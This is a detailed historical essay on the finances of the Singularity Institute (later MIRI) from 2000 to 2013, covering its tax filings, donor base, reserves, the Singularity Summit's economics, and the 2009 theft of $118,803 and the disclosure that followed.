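# Money, theft and transparency at the Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2013

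## The institute and the rules for a small charity's accounts

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small California charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In its tax return for 2009, it disclosed a loss of $118,803 to theft, close to a fifth of its revenue that year. Donors also worried about how the institute was run. Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the tax filings, was posted on LessWrong, the discussion site that the institute had founded. One reader replied that a single failure of internal controls, the routines an organization uses to prevent or catch error and theft, is evidence of future ones. Another pointed out that the institute was also promoting a general method of clear thinking, and that a small charity that loses over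 $100,000 this way has very likely failed to think clearly somewhere.

### From Georgia to Silicon Valley

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins incorporated the institute in Georgia on July 27, 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a footnoted wiki chronology that Issa Rice began. In April 2001 the institute announced its tax-exempt status and began to take donations. The founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but by MIRI's own account Yudkowsky realized between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and most of the research turned to that. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gave the mission as ensuring "that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society."

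In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and it soon gained richer donors. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched up to $100,000 in other people's gifts that winter and joined the board of advisors. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, its annual public conference, at Stanford. Entry was free until 2008, when, as Reinhart notes, the institute started charging for registration and accepting sponsors. The fourth Summit, in New York in October 2009, drew more than 800 people, with weekend tickets priced at $498, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009). So by the autumn of the theft, a very small staff was handling ticket sales, sponsorships and event bills as well as donations.

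The institute was small when Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff in February 2011. According to the notes, published as Karnofsky (2011), the institute reported gross receipts of $631,794 for 2009 and spending of around $500,000 a year. Four people drew full-time salaries. Visiting fellows, under a program begun in 2009, lived and worked there in return for room and board and, in some cases, $1,500 a month. Both sides treated the spending figure as a rough estimate, and it was probably low, since the institute's return for 2010 lists expenses of $644,669.

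The institute's salaried staff had grown to seven by December 2011, when it reported in *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011) that it had roughly $500,000 in the bank and a payroll of about $350,000 a year. The stolen money would have covered that payroll for four months. The institute's plan for 2011 included securing lines of credit to smooth out "recurring cash-flow pinches" around payroll and the rent of event spaces.

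### The people, and a new name

Yudkowsky remained the institute's best-known researcher and sat on its board. In 2009 he finished a long run of essays on rationality, most of which became the seed of LessWrong. He did not run the organization day to day. Tyler Emerson did that as executive director from 2004 until he left in early 2009. Michael Vassar introduced himself as president on February 16 of that year. In *Introducing Myself* (Vassar, 2009), he promised to recruit research fellows and find outside scholars whose work the institute could support with grants. The theft came to light during his first year in charge.

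Amy Willey (now Amy Willey Labenz) arrived as an intern that September. She told the editors of Timelines in 2022 that she had uncovered the theft in November. The institute hired her in December, partly for that reason. She started as chief compliance officer and became chief operating officer in April 2010.

Two more managers came in 2011. Louie Helm, a longtime volunteer, became director of development, in charge of fundraising, at the end of that summer. Luke Muehlhauser started as an intern in April, became a paid researcher around the time Helm was appointed, and was executive director by November. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser said that Vassar was leaving to start a medical company and would keep the title of president without a salary. Vassar's presidency ended in January 2012, according to *Michael Vassar*, his contributor biography on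 Edge.

Singularity University, a separate organization, bought the Summit conference in December 2012, and as part of the deal the institute agreed to stop calling itself the Singularity Institute to avoid confusion between the two. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on January 30, 2013, and added that researchers had said they would feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. By then the institute had also passed its rationality training to a new organization, the Center for Applied Rationality, leaving it with only research.

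| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 16, 2009 | Vassar announces himself as president | Vassar |
| September 2009 | Willey begins an internship | Timelines |
| October 3–4, 2009 | Fourth Singularity Summit, New York | Timelines |
| November 2009 | The institute discovers the theft | Timelines |
| December 2009 | Willey joins the staff as chief compliance officer | Timelines |
| April 2010 | Willey becomes chief operating officer | Timelines |
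| February 2011 | GiveWell interviews the staff | Karnofsky |
| August 2011 | The institute issues its strategic plan | Singularity Institute |
| End of summer 2011 | Helm becomes director of development | Muehlhauser |
| November 2011 | Muehlhauser becomes executive director | Timelines |
| January 2012 | Vassar's presidency ends | Edge |
| First half of 2012 | The institute wins stipulated judgments (court judgments on terms that the parties have agreed) for repayment of the stolen money | Timelines |
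| May 2012 | Karnofsky publishes a critique of the institute | Timelines |
| December 2012 | Singularity University acquires the Summit | MIRI |
| January 30, 2013 | The institute becomes MIRI | MIRI |

### What a charity reports on Form 990

Most of what outsiders know about the institute's money comes from Form 990, the yearly return that most tax-exempt organizations in the United States must file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Current rules allow an organization with revenue under $200,000 and assets under $500,000 to file a shorter version, the 990-EZ, and one with revenue under $50,000 to send only an electronic postcard, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

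The limits were higher in 2008 and 2009, and the institute switched back and forth between the two forms. Reinhart's first draft, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), lists a 990-EZ for each year from 2002 to 2004, the full form from 2005 to 2007, a 990-EZ again for 2008, and the full form for 2009. The 2009 switch was lucky for donors because the full form, unlike the 990-EZ, requires a charity to state whether it became aware during the year of a significant diversion of assets. This is the IRS's term for unauthorized use of a charity's money or property, including theft.

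The first page is a summary that a donor can read in a minute. On its *Form 990* (2013), for example, the Foresight Institute, a technology charity, reported three voting board members (two of them independent), no employees, and contributions that had risen from $175,803 to $761,037 in a year. An independent board member is, roughly, one whom the organization does not pay and who has no material business with it. The number of independent members gives a donor some idea of whether anyone on the board could challenge the managers.

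The later pages of the return give more detail. In Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a data site's version of MIRI's return for 2022, they include the pay and weekly hours of named officers, the assets and debts at both ends of the year, and a split of the $5.3 million in spending between programs ($3.8 million), management ($1.4 million) and fundraising ($0.1 million). They also have yes-or-no questions on governance, such as whether the charity has a conflict-of-interest policy, and space for written explanations. All the spending figures are totals by category, so a reader can learn what a charity spent on travel in a year but cannot look up a particular payment or find out who received it.

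Anyone may read these returns. In 2011 Reinhart got the institute's from two charity databases, GuideStar, which required registration, and the Foundation Center. ProPublica now offers copies from 2001 onward. The returns appear months after the year they cover. In the spring of 2011 Reinhart was still working from the return for 2009, and MIRI's chief financial officer did not sign the return for 2022 until November 2023.

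A larger weakness is that the figures are the charity's own. For the 2022 return, an outside firm prepared a draft, MIRI's managers sent back corrections, and the firm completed the final version. Nobody in that process is responsible for checking whether the underlying records are true, and even simple mistakes can get through. Reinhart thought that the institute's 2005 return overstated its year-end assets by $70,179 because someone had listed certain expenses without subtracting them from the balance. Reinhart had never worked with such filings and asked other readers to check the point, so the error is probable but not established. If Reinhart was right, the error stayed in a public document for about five years before a volunteer noticed it.

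### How one person can hide a theft

Suppose a charity's bookkeeper can send payments from the bank account and also reconciles it every month, which means comparing the bank statement with the charity's ledger and explaining any difference. The bookkeeper transfers $3,000 to a personal account and enters it in the ledger as a deposit on a conference hall. At the end of the month, the statement and the ledger both show $3,000 going out, so the bookkeeper truthfully tells the director that the totals agree. The payee's name on the statement would reveal the theft, but only the bookkeeper reads the statement.

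The usual remedy is to divide the work. If a second person receives the statement directly from the bank and compares it with the books, the bookkeeper can hide a theft only if that person is careless or an accomplice. A charity can also require two people to approve any payment above a set amount, or give a board member view-only access to the account. These safeguards work only if people do the checking, which for the board member means logging in and looking at the account.

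With four salaried employees, it is hard to give every financial task to a different person, and small charities often let one trusted worker do them all. Small size only partly excuses this, because an unpaid director could read the bank statement in perhaps an hour a month and would find the $3,000 transfer in the example.

Form 990 would not reveal a theft recorded as an ordinary expense. If a stolen $3,000 is entered in the ledger as a conference cost, whoever prepares the return reports it with the other conference costs, and the return balances. A tidy return is therefore weak evidence that nobody is stealing. A theft shows up on the form only after the charity has found it by other means and disclosed it.

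### What an audit adds

In an independent audit, an outside accountant examines an organization's financial statements and tests them against evidence that the staff do not control. The auditor asks the bank to confirm the balances directly, then picks a sample of payments from the ledger and asks for the invoice or contract behind each one. This sampling could expose the false hall deposit, since no hall ever sent an invoice. The auditor also looks at who can approve spending and who checks it, and finally signs an opinion on whether the statements are fair in all material respects.

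An audit could also miss a theft. Auditors test samples and concentrate on errors large enough to mislead a reader of the accounts, and a determined thief can forge an invoice. Audits are also expensive, at least for an organization of the institute's size in 2009. MIRI spent $63,478 on accounting services of all kinds in 2022, according to Siviq, though by then it was much larger, with 32 employees.

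A review is cheaper than an audit. The accountant questions the managers and looks for figures that seem out of line, but does not test the records as an auditor would. Reviews and audits are easy to confuse in a list of a charity's documents, and the institute has published both. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* has accountant's reviews for 2012 to 2015, auditor's reports from 2016 onward, and tax returns going back to 2000. For 2009 it has only the tax return, and no outside accountant's report on the books the institute used to prepare it.

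## What the tax filings show about income, spending and reserves

When Reinhart began examining the institute's accounts, he had no affiliation with it and had never given it money, although he had just promised on LessWrong to pay for one person's place at its rationality camp. He wondered whether he should give more. In April 2011 Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on the site, had shown readers how to evaluate a charity, using the Girl Scouts as the example, and Reinhart decided to try the same with the institute.

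After reading the returns, he published what he had expected to find. He had guessed, without much confidence, that the institute was losing money. He had assumed that the Singularity Summit lost money too, based on what he had seen of games industry conferences. He had also expected Yudkowsky to earn about $70,000 and the institute to have a broad base of small donors. He wrote that he "was off base on all counts." He also warned readers that the work had persuaded him that the institute deserved donations, and that he could not keep this belief out of his writing.

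He copied the figures from the eight returns for 2002 to 2009 into a spreadsheet and grouped the spending under headings such as officers' pay, contracts, travel and programs. He left the rows for 2000 and 2001 blank because he did not have those returns, which MIRI has since posted. He then recalculated the balances. A charity's opening balance plus its revenue minus its expenses should equal its closing balance, which should match the next year's opening balance.

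### Two balances that did not match

Apart from the year of the theft, the sums were wrong twice. The 2004 return gives a closing balance of $32,445.76, but the correct sum is $32,450.41. Reinhart put the gap at $4.86, although his own two figures differ by $4.65. The balance sheet in the same return repeats the wrong number, but the 2005 return opens with the right one, so he took it for a typing error. The amount is trivial, but it shows that the check can catch errors of less than five dollars.

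The second gap was $70,179, the amount by which he thought the 2005 return overstated year-end assets. He calculated that the institute should have started 2006 with $165,284, but the 2006 return lists $95,105, 42% less. He suspected the preparer of leaving out program costs, which the 2005 return lists as about $72,000 in the section where a charity describes its programs. He added that the later returns correctly continue from the lower figure, and concluded that no money was missing.

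His conclusion is probably right, but the later returns support it less than they seem to. If $70,179 really had disappeared in 2005, and the preparer had started the next return from the true bank balance, the later returns would agree with one another just as well. The similarity to the $72,000 is better evidence, though the two sums differ by $1,821. The ledger and bank statements for 2005 would settle the question, but neither is public.

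The 2009 theft also appeared in the spreadsheet as a balance lower than the calculated one. Reinhart could tell that this wasn't another paperwork mistake only because the institute had reported the theft.

### Surpluses and a thin reserve

The institute took in more than it spent in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008. Reinhart thought that in 2008 it was spending what was left from an unusually good 2007. That is plausible, since a charity that receives a few large checks in one year will often spend them in the next. A single year's deficit is therefore not much of a warning. The 2009 surplus leaves out the stolen money.

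He read the growth in assets as a sign that the institute used its funds well without overspending. The figures support only the claim that it did not overspend. A surplus shows that an organization spent less than it received, and the tax returns would look the same if it had spent the money badly.

Reinhart was less happy with the reserves. The institute did not have enough to cover a year at its current rate of spending, so a sharp fall in donations would have forced it to cut programs. He suggested that it build up a year's worth. ProPublica's figures from the 2010 return imply that the institute began that year with net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of about $169,600, enough for a little over three months of spending at the 2010 rate. Without the theft, it would have had enough for more than five months.

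The institute seems to have aimed for a reserve of less than a year's spending. Its staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that they wanted some money on hand for conferences and possible hires, and that "having a slight surplus is a good thing." The returns also give a somewhat flattering picture of the reserve, because they show the balance only on December 31. The institute ran at least two of its fundraisers around the turn of the year, and its plan for 2011 mentions trouble covering payroll at other times.

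A charity needs a larger reserve if its income could drop suddenly. At the institute, that risk depended on very few people.

### A handful of large donors

Gifts to the institute rose sharply in 2006, when new large donors arrived. Reinhart found that three people gave most of the donated money in 2007: Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, for a total of $323,000. He compiled his list of donors from the 2009 return, which detailed major gifts from earlier years, and the institute's website, which named donors for 2010. The institute also told him about Thiel's gift in 2006. He left out known gifts under $5,000 and warned that the list was incomplete, so it shows who the large donors were but not how much small donors gave in total.

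Thiel became more important after that. The institute told Karnofsky that it had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, twice the 2007 gift. That would be between 36% and 50% of its income, but the estimate of total income was too low. The 2010 return shows contributions of $756,002 and revenue of $914,898, so Thiel's share was about a third of donations and 27% of revenue. If the whole $250,000 arrived within 2010, it was nearly as large as that year's surplus of $270,229. Without it, the institute would have roughly broken even and rebuilt almost none of its reserve.

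Large donors can also stop giving. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a page of lifetime totals, credits Cartmell with $146,700, so about half of Cartmell's total came in 2007. The Thiel Foundation's total is $1,627,000, but MIRI lists it among past contributors.

Still, relying on large donors made some sense, because an organization with four salaried employees can look after one donor who gives $250,000 far more easily than 2,500 donors who give $100 each. The institute also used rich supporters to attract smaller donors. In the winter of 2010–2011, according to Timelines, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match other people's donations up to $125,000, much as Thiel had done five years earlier. Reinhart wanted a broader base of donors for stability, but he did not object to large gifts alongside it.

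### Whether the Summit paid for itself

The Summit was the obvious alternative to donations as a source of income. Its cost is hard to find in the returns. For example, the institute reported spending $101,577 on the 2007 conference, but Reinhart noticed that it spread the sum over several parts of the form, so no single line gives the total. He found that costs rose each year and that income from tickets and sponsors kept up. He dated the first such income to 2007, a year before the institute began to charge for entry, but did not explain where it came from.

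He was most surprised that the Summit made a surplus in 2010. He wrote before that year's return was available, so he cannot have learned this from a filing. He probably heard it from the institute's staff, with whom he had discussed the 2010 figures. They also told Karnofsky that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive." The 2010 return shows that the institute earned $158,891 from its programs, and all such income up to 2009 had come from the Summit. But the summary figures do not deduct the cost of the conference from this income, so they do not show whether it made a surplus.

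A slight surplus from the Summit could easily depend on what the institute counted as a cost. Amy Willey was executive producer of the Summits from 2010 to 2012, according to Timelines, while also serving as chief operating officer. If the Summit's accounts left out her time and that of other staff, including it might turn the surplus into a small loss. The organizers seem to have been careful with money. When Reinhart said he had no idea what they spent on food and tablecloths, someone replied that in 2010 they had served food at a nearby bakery because the hotel's catering was more expensive.

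Reinhart argued that if the conference covered its costs, it effectively brought in new donors, contacts between researchers, and coverage in outlets such as *Popular Science*, the *Guardian* and *TIME* for free. He did not count the attention of a very small staff, which the institute could have put into research. Some supporters also doubted that the institute should be running the event at all. Timelines quotes one of them, Joshua Fox, who welcomed the sale of the Summit in December 2012 because it "was always off-topic for SI."

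Judging by its accounts for the following year, the institute could do without the money. Program income fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013, according to ProPublica, while total spending fell by $612,006, more than twice as much. The institute also handed over its rationality training in that period, so the Summit explains only part of the saving.

### The returns for 2010 to 2012

Reinhart predicted that the 2010 return would show income from a wider range of sources, but that the institute would still depend on large donors. In December 2011 he announced that he would add the new figures within about a week. That notice is still at the top of his post, and the filings he lists still end with 2009. ProPublica publishes the main figures for each year from 2010, so the comparison is now easy to make. The last row of the table is calculated from those figures.

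| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $914,898 | $946,356 | $1,633,946 |
| of which contributions | $756,002 | $664,211 | $1,006,055 |
| of which program income | $158,891 | $282,134 | $295,086 |
| of which sales of assets | $0 | $0 | $332,324 |
| Expenses | $644,669 | $955,744 | $1,314,099 |
| Surplus or deficit | $270,229 | –$9,388 | $319,847 |
| Total assets, end of year | $462,470 | $439,304 | $758,388 |
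| Net assets, end of year | $439,831 | $430,443 | $752,290 |
| Net assets in months of that year's spending | 8.2 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

In 2010, contributions alone exceeded the institute's gross receipts for 2009. People at the institute had told Reinhart that it had more individual donors than ever before, but these figures do not include a count of donors.

Income became more varied in 2011, when programs brought in 30% of revenue, up from 17%. That share rose partly because contributions fell by 12%. The year-end appeal also started slowly. By December 28 readers were commenting on a LessWrong post whose title said that a $100,000 fundraiser was "only 20% filled so far." The first half of Reinhart's prediction therefore came true in a weak sense, since program revenue grew while contributions shrank. Thiel's $250,000 bears out the second half for 2010. The totals for 2011 and 2012 do not show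 how much the largest donors gave.

Spending changed more than income. It doubled between 2010 and 2012, although the institute had told Karnofsky in February 2011 that it had no immediate plans for more funding. As a result, the reserve grew in dollars but covered fewer months of spending. The institute put its bank balance at roughly $500,000 in December 2011, while its tax return shows total assets of $439,304 at month's end. Rounding and a few weeks of bills could explain the difference, but a donor who relied on the announcement would have thought the institute slightly more financially secure than it was.

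The large surplus in 2012 came from asset sales. Without the $332,324 they brought in, the institute would have finished the year with a deficit of about $12,500. The summary does not identify what was sold, but the Summit is by far the most likely asset. It was sold that December, and the institute seems to have had little else to sell, since its total assets a year earlier were only $439,304, most of it presumably cash. Having sold its conference, the institute could not expect to repeat that surplus in the same way.

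Reinhart's check on the balances also shows a small gap in these years. Net assets at the end of 2011 plus the 2012 surplus come to $750,290, which is $2,000 less than the institute reported. This may not be a mistake, because the form allows adjustments that are neither revenue nor expenses.

The institute finally passed the target of holding a year's spending in reserve in 2013, its first year as MIRI. Contributions reached $1,329,419, sales of assets brought in another $365,806, and spending fell by almost half. It ended the year with net assets of $1,778,189, about two and a half times what it spent that year.

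### What the returns leave out

Reinhart made four suggestions to the institute, including that it save more and that it move out of the San Francisco Bay Area, because researchers who accept less than the market rate can live better on it somewhere cheaper. The institute stayed, and by July 2013 it was posting on Twitter as MIRIBerkeley. One argument for staying was that moving might have made it harder to meet people like Thiel, whose first matching offer had come within a year of the institute's move to the Bay Area.

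His other two suggestions were that the institute break down its program costs in more detail than the law requires, and that it tell supporters from time to time what Yudkowsky and the other researchers were working on. Karnofsky's notes show how much a breakdown could add. According to them, the visiting fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year, equal to more than a quarter of all spending in 2010. The staff also said that the program had almost paid for itself in donations. A donor could not check either statement against the returns Reinhart used, because they mixed the program's costs with those of the Summit and listed some of them under other headings.

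Even a perfect breakdown would not have let a donor judge whether the work was worth its cost. Reinhart tried to judge this by comparing years. He considered 2009 more productive than 2008, because the institute had held a larger Summit and started the fellows program, and also cheaper. He also listed ten papers and talks from 2009, in wording taken from the institute. Four of them were talks at its own Summit. The list shows that people were busy, but neither it nor the tax return shows whether any of the papers was correct or useful, or whether they made a disaster caused by AI any less likely, which was the reason for giving.

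"Tax documents can only tell us so much," he acknowledged. His list of next steps included finding out what the institute would do with more money and working out how donors could verify the value of its core research. He had no answer to the second question but decided to donate anyway, on top of the camp place he had already promised. He also urged other donors to say publicly that they had given, and critics to write up their objections.

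Some time after the institute became MIRI, Reinhart wrote in a comment that he had donated. He said that he was very impressed by the steady flow of papers that year, and that he lacked the expertise to evaluate them. MIRI puts his lifetime donations at $50,050.

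## What is known about the 2009 theft

In its tax return for 2009, the institute described the loss of $118,803 as "Misappropriation of assets, by a contractor." It seems never to have published a full account of the theft. The other details come from a few short statements by its managers, comments on LessWrong and calculations from the tax returns. These sources differ on how much money was taken, how many people took it and what kind of legal case followed.

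### From the discovery to the judgments

Willey discovered the theft in November 2009, about two months after she arrived as an intern. According to comments under *SIAI Fundraising*, police arrested one person that December. An early report put the loss at $51,000.

Vassar emailed supporters the same month. A reader later summarized the email on LessWrong. According to this summary, the institute had trusted someone who then took advantage of that trust, it had to limit what it said while legal action was pending, and anyone with questions could write to Vassar. The reader did not know whether the email had gone only to donors or to all newsletter subscribers.

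The larger figure became public with the tax return, after the board had decided to report the loss. When Reinhart reviewed the return in April 2011, the institute was still trying to recover the money through the courts. One reader of his post found it hard to imagine how anyone could steal so much and asked whether the staff were free to explain. Someone who seemed to have inside knowledge of the institute replied that the case had been in criminal court as of a few weeks earlier and that most of the money was still missing.

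Another reader asked to see the civil complaint, which would normally be a public record. After learning that the case was criminal, the reader requested the police report and the contractor's contract instead, and reasonably asked how publishing them could hurt the institute's chances of repayment. A charity that names a suspect before a verdict risks a libel suit, and prosecutors often prefer that witnesses say little. But the institute could have explained which of its own checks had failed without raising either concern.

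After Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011, he took questions from readers, one of whom later recalled him saying that the case was still open and scheduled for trial. In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) complained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that he had still not seen a satisfactory public explanation. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, agreed in general terms with the criticism of the institute's past competence, but his comment did not mention the theft.

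That July he wrote in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that "two former employees stole $118,000 from SI." Earlier that year, the institute had finally won stipulated judgments against both for the full amounts, and it had so far recovered several thousand dollars. His three sentences on the theft are still the most informative public statement about the case by anyone in charge of the institute.

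The two sides agree on the terms of a stipulated judgment, so there is no trial at which a witness describes how the money was taken. People sometimes settle weak claims to avoid the cost of a trial, but usually for less than the full amount. Both defendants accepted a debt for everything the institute said they had stolen, which is fairly good evidence that its claim was sound.

### More than a fifth of the budget

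Karnofsky compared the loss with a 2009 budget of $541,080, and it was 22% of that amount. The stolen money was nearly as much as Thiel's 2007 gift and would have paid for almost eight months of the visiting fellows program.

The theft hurt the reserve more, taking roughly two-fifths of the net assets the institute would otherwise have had at the end of 2009.

The theft also probably turned a surplus for 2009 into a loss. If Karnofsky's budget figure is the year's total spending, as seems likely, the institute took in about $90,700 more than it spent. After the theft, it was about $28,000 poorer than when the year began. This fits Reinhart's remark in his first draft that assets would have started growing again in 2009 if not for the theft.

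### $51,000 or $118,803

The larger figure is almost certainly the more accurate total. The $51,000 dates from the first weeks of the case, when the institute may not have finished going through its accounts. It prepared the tax return months later and gave the loss to the dollar, which suggests that someone had added up individual payments. One LessWrong commenter also concluded that the theft must have turned out to be more extensive than people first thought. Muehlhauser's $118,000 is the larger figure rounded down.

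Another possible explanation is that the $51,000 was only the part that police connected to the person they arrested, and the rest was later attributed to someone else. Muehlhauser's phrase "the full amounts they stole" suggests that each defendant owed a separate sum. The judgments would show whether one of those sums was close to $51,000.

The true loss may have been somewhat higher than $118,803, which is best treated as the amount the institute could identify. A charity has little reason to exaggerate an embarrassing loss, but it could easily miss part of it.

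### One contractor or two employees

The return mentions one contractor. Vassar's email, as the reader summarized it, was also about one person, and the commenter who seemed to be an insider believed only one contractor had the necessary access to the accounts. Only Muehlhauser wrote of two people, and he called both employees.

He is probably right about the number. He was not at the institute in 2009 and knew about the theft only from colleagues and records, but he was in charge when it won the judgments and had good reason to know how many defendants there were. The earlier reports do not really contradict him, because a second person could have helped or received some of the money without having access to the institute's accounts. The institute may have learned of this only after it filed the return.

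He is less reliable on whether they were employees. In conversation, people often call anyone who works for an organization an employee. The institute had to be more careful on a tax form, because an employer withholds tax from an employee's pay but not from a contractor's. The person with access to the accounts was therefore very likely a contractor. The other may have been an employee, but no public statement describes that person's job.

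### When the money was taken

The theft took place no later than December 2009, the month of the arrest and Vassar's email. Some later accounts wrongly date it to 2010, an easy mistake because the institute could not have filed its return for 2009 until that year.

Reinhart's check on the balances suggests that the stealing began in 2009, though the return shows only that the institute became aware of the loss that year. *SIAI An Examination* attributes the low closing balance for 2009 to the theft. If a thief had taken part of the money in 2008 and disguised it as ordinary expenses, the balance at the end of 2008 would already have been lower, and that part would not have shown up as a gap a year later.

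This reasoning fails if the institute's books for 2008 listed cash that was no longer in the bank. Anyone who compared the books with a bank statement at the end of that year would have noticed, but it is unclear whether anyone made that comparison. Most or all of the theft probably took place in 2009.

### A criminal case and a debt

In 2011 people close to the institute described a criminal case, but a stipulated judgment for repayment sounds like the end of a civil suit. Both descriptions can be correct, because the state can prosecute a theft while the victim separately sues for the money. California courts can also order a convicted thief to repay the victim, who can enforce the order much like a civil judgment. Muehlhauser did not say whether the institute had sued or relied on a repayment order in the criminal case.

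The trial date that the reader remembered does not show which kind of case it was, since either kind can end in an agreement shortly before trial. Muehlhauser did not mention a conviction, a guilty plea or a sentence. The institute seems to have made no public statement about how the criminal case ended, so it is known only that police arrested one person and that a court later ordered two people to repay what the institute said they had stolen.

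### How the theft was possible

The most direct explanation came from the commenter who was likely an insider, who said that the contractor needed access to the accounts to do the job and that the institute did not have adequate controls on that access. The commenter qualified this with "as far as I know," but the return also attributes the theft to a contractor, and the size of the loss makes it hard to argue that the controls were adequate.

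An organization with only a few staff may reasonably hire a contractor to pay its bills, so giving one access was not in itself a mistake. The institute also reportedly had a part-time finance officer, who did not catch the theft. It is unclear whether this officer received the bank statements or only reports the contractor had prepared.

A theft of this size should have been visible to anyone who looked. Spread over 2009, it comes to about $10,000 a month, when the institute was spending about $45,000 a month. A few large payments would have stood out on a bank statement, and many small ones, though harder to spot individually, would have pushed spending well over what the managers expected.

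The number of accounts was one of several things that made it less likely that anyone would look. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that the institute had since consolidated its accounts so that there were fewer to watch, which implies that in 2009 the money was spread across more accounts than the staff could easily follow.

The institute's records of its income were also untidy. Michael Anissimov, who compiled its public list of donors, said in 2011 that he had gone through thousands of PayPal records to make the list. Payments for the Summit were mixed in with donations, and he had to separate them by eye. There is no evidence that the thieves used PayPal, but an organization that cannot easily tell how much of its income came from donations and how much from ticket sales will also have trouble noticing that its balance is too low.

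Vassar was new to the job for most of 2009 and may not have known what a normal month's spending looked like. A false payment to a hotel or caterer would also have attracted less attention around the October Summit than in a quiet month.

An intern, Willey, found the theft within about two months, which suggests that the thieves had not hidden it very well. If so, an earlier check by almost anyone might have saved much of the money. But Willey may have been unusually careful or lucky, and no public source describes what she noticed.

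The method of the theft is also unknown. The contractor could have written checks, made transfers, used a payment card or invented suppliers, and each method requires a different safeguard. A second signature on checks, for example, would not stop an online transfer. Without knowing the method, a donor could not judge whether the controls the institute introduced later would have prevented the theft.

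### How much of the money came back

By July 2012, more than two and a half years after the theft was discovered, the institute had recovered "several thousand dollars." Even $9,000 would be less than 8% of the loss.

The judgments did not guarantee repayment of the rest. A creditor who wins a judgment still has to collect the money, usually from wages, bank accounts or property. People who have stolen from an employer have often spent the money, and a person with a low income might need many years to repay a debt of this size. Muehlhauser wrote that the judgments were "forcing them to pay back the full amounts." They were legally required to do so, but they may not have been able to.

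The institute does not seem to have counted on getting the money. If it had recorded the unpaid debt as an asset after winning the judgments, its net assets would have jumped by more than $100,000 in 2012. ProPublica's figures show no such jump. Net assets rose by almost exactly the year's surplus, and nearly all of the revenue came from donations, program income and asset sales.

The institute's 2013 figures also show no sign of a large repayment. It reported $3,079 in miscellaneous revenue, and its net assets rose by $5,609 more than its surplus. Either sum could include repayments from the thieves, but both could just as well have come from something else, such as a rise in the value of investments.

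This is only a rough test, because the institute reported no miscellaneous revenue from 2010 to 2012 even though it had recovered several thousand dollars by mid-2012. It must have entered that money somewhere else, perhaps as a reduction in expenses, and it may have recorded later payments the same way. A repayment of the whole $118,803 in one year would be hard to miss, but a few hundred dollars a month could easily go unnoticed in the summary figures.

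The only recovery on record is the several thousand dollars that Muehlhauser reported. The institute does not appear to have published an updated total since then.

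## How common thefts from charities are, and how often they are reported

When the theft came up again in July 2012, Muehlhauser argued on LessWrong that losses of this size are more common than they look, because many charities never report them. He knew of one that had lost more than the institute and told nobody. He wrote that donors punish a charity for the theft and give it no credit for disclosing it. A member of the institute's board replied that the board had discussed this at a meeting and had disclosed the loss anyway, because it did not want secrets that someone could expose and felt that it owed donors honesty. The board member had also read online that a typical embezzler steals from many charities before one accepts the embarrassment of prosecuting. Critics answered that a loss this large should not happen at all at an organization this small.

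### A duty to disclose

The IRS added the question about diversions of assets when it redesigned Form 990 in 2008, according to The Tax Adviser's *Charitable Diversions* (2014). For the 2009 tax year, the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2010) required a charity to answer yes if it had discovered diversions that year worth more than the lowest of three amounts: 5% of its gross receipts, 5% of its total assets at the end of the year, or $250,000. This applied regardless of when the theft had taken place or whether the charity had recovered any of the money. A charity that answered yes had to explain what had happened, how much was involved and what it had done about it, without naming the culprit.

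The institute's loss was far over the limit. Five percent of its gross receipts of $631,794 is about $31,600. The limit based on assets was even lower, partly because the theft had shrunk them. If the institute had few debts, 5% of its assets at the end of 2009 was roughly $8,500, a fourteenth of the loss. Even the early figure of $51,000 would have required a yes.

The institute also could not have avoided the question by filing the 990-EZ again, because for 2009 the IRS (2009) required the full form from any organization with gross receipts of $500,000 or more. The board therefore had a legal duty to report the theft, and the decision was less voluntary than the board member made it sound.

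Many charities disclosed less than they should have, though. The American Legacy Foundation lost $3.4 million to a former employee but told the IRS only that the loss was more than $250,000, according to Tax Analysts' *Lawmakers React to Incomplete Disclosure of Charitable Asset Diversions* (2013). The foundation explained that a Justice Department investigation was under way at the time. The institute was also waiting on a criminal case, but it reported its loss to the dollar. Specialists told the *Washington Post* that there was no established penalty for incomplete disclosure, so the institute would have risked little by being vaguer.

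The institute also did more than the form required. Vassar emailed supporters in December 2009, months before the return was due, and someone had evidently gone to the police by then. An early report of the arrest, which a reader quoted under *SIAI Fundraising*, named the institute as the victim. After that, leaving the theft off the tax return would not have kept it secret for long. Going to the police was probably the harder decision, and many charities avoid it.

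### How many charities report a theft

The institute is presumably one of the 285 organizations that reported a diversion on their returns for 2009. The IRS reviewed their filings and other public information, and its *Exempt Organizations Examinations* puts their combined losses at roughly $170 million. The average loss was about $600,000, five times what the institute lost, but a handful of cases involved Ponzi schemes, which can raise an average a great deal. Many of the organizations had not explained what happened, although the form required it.

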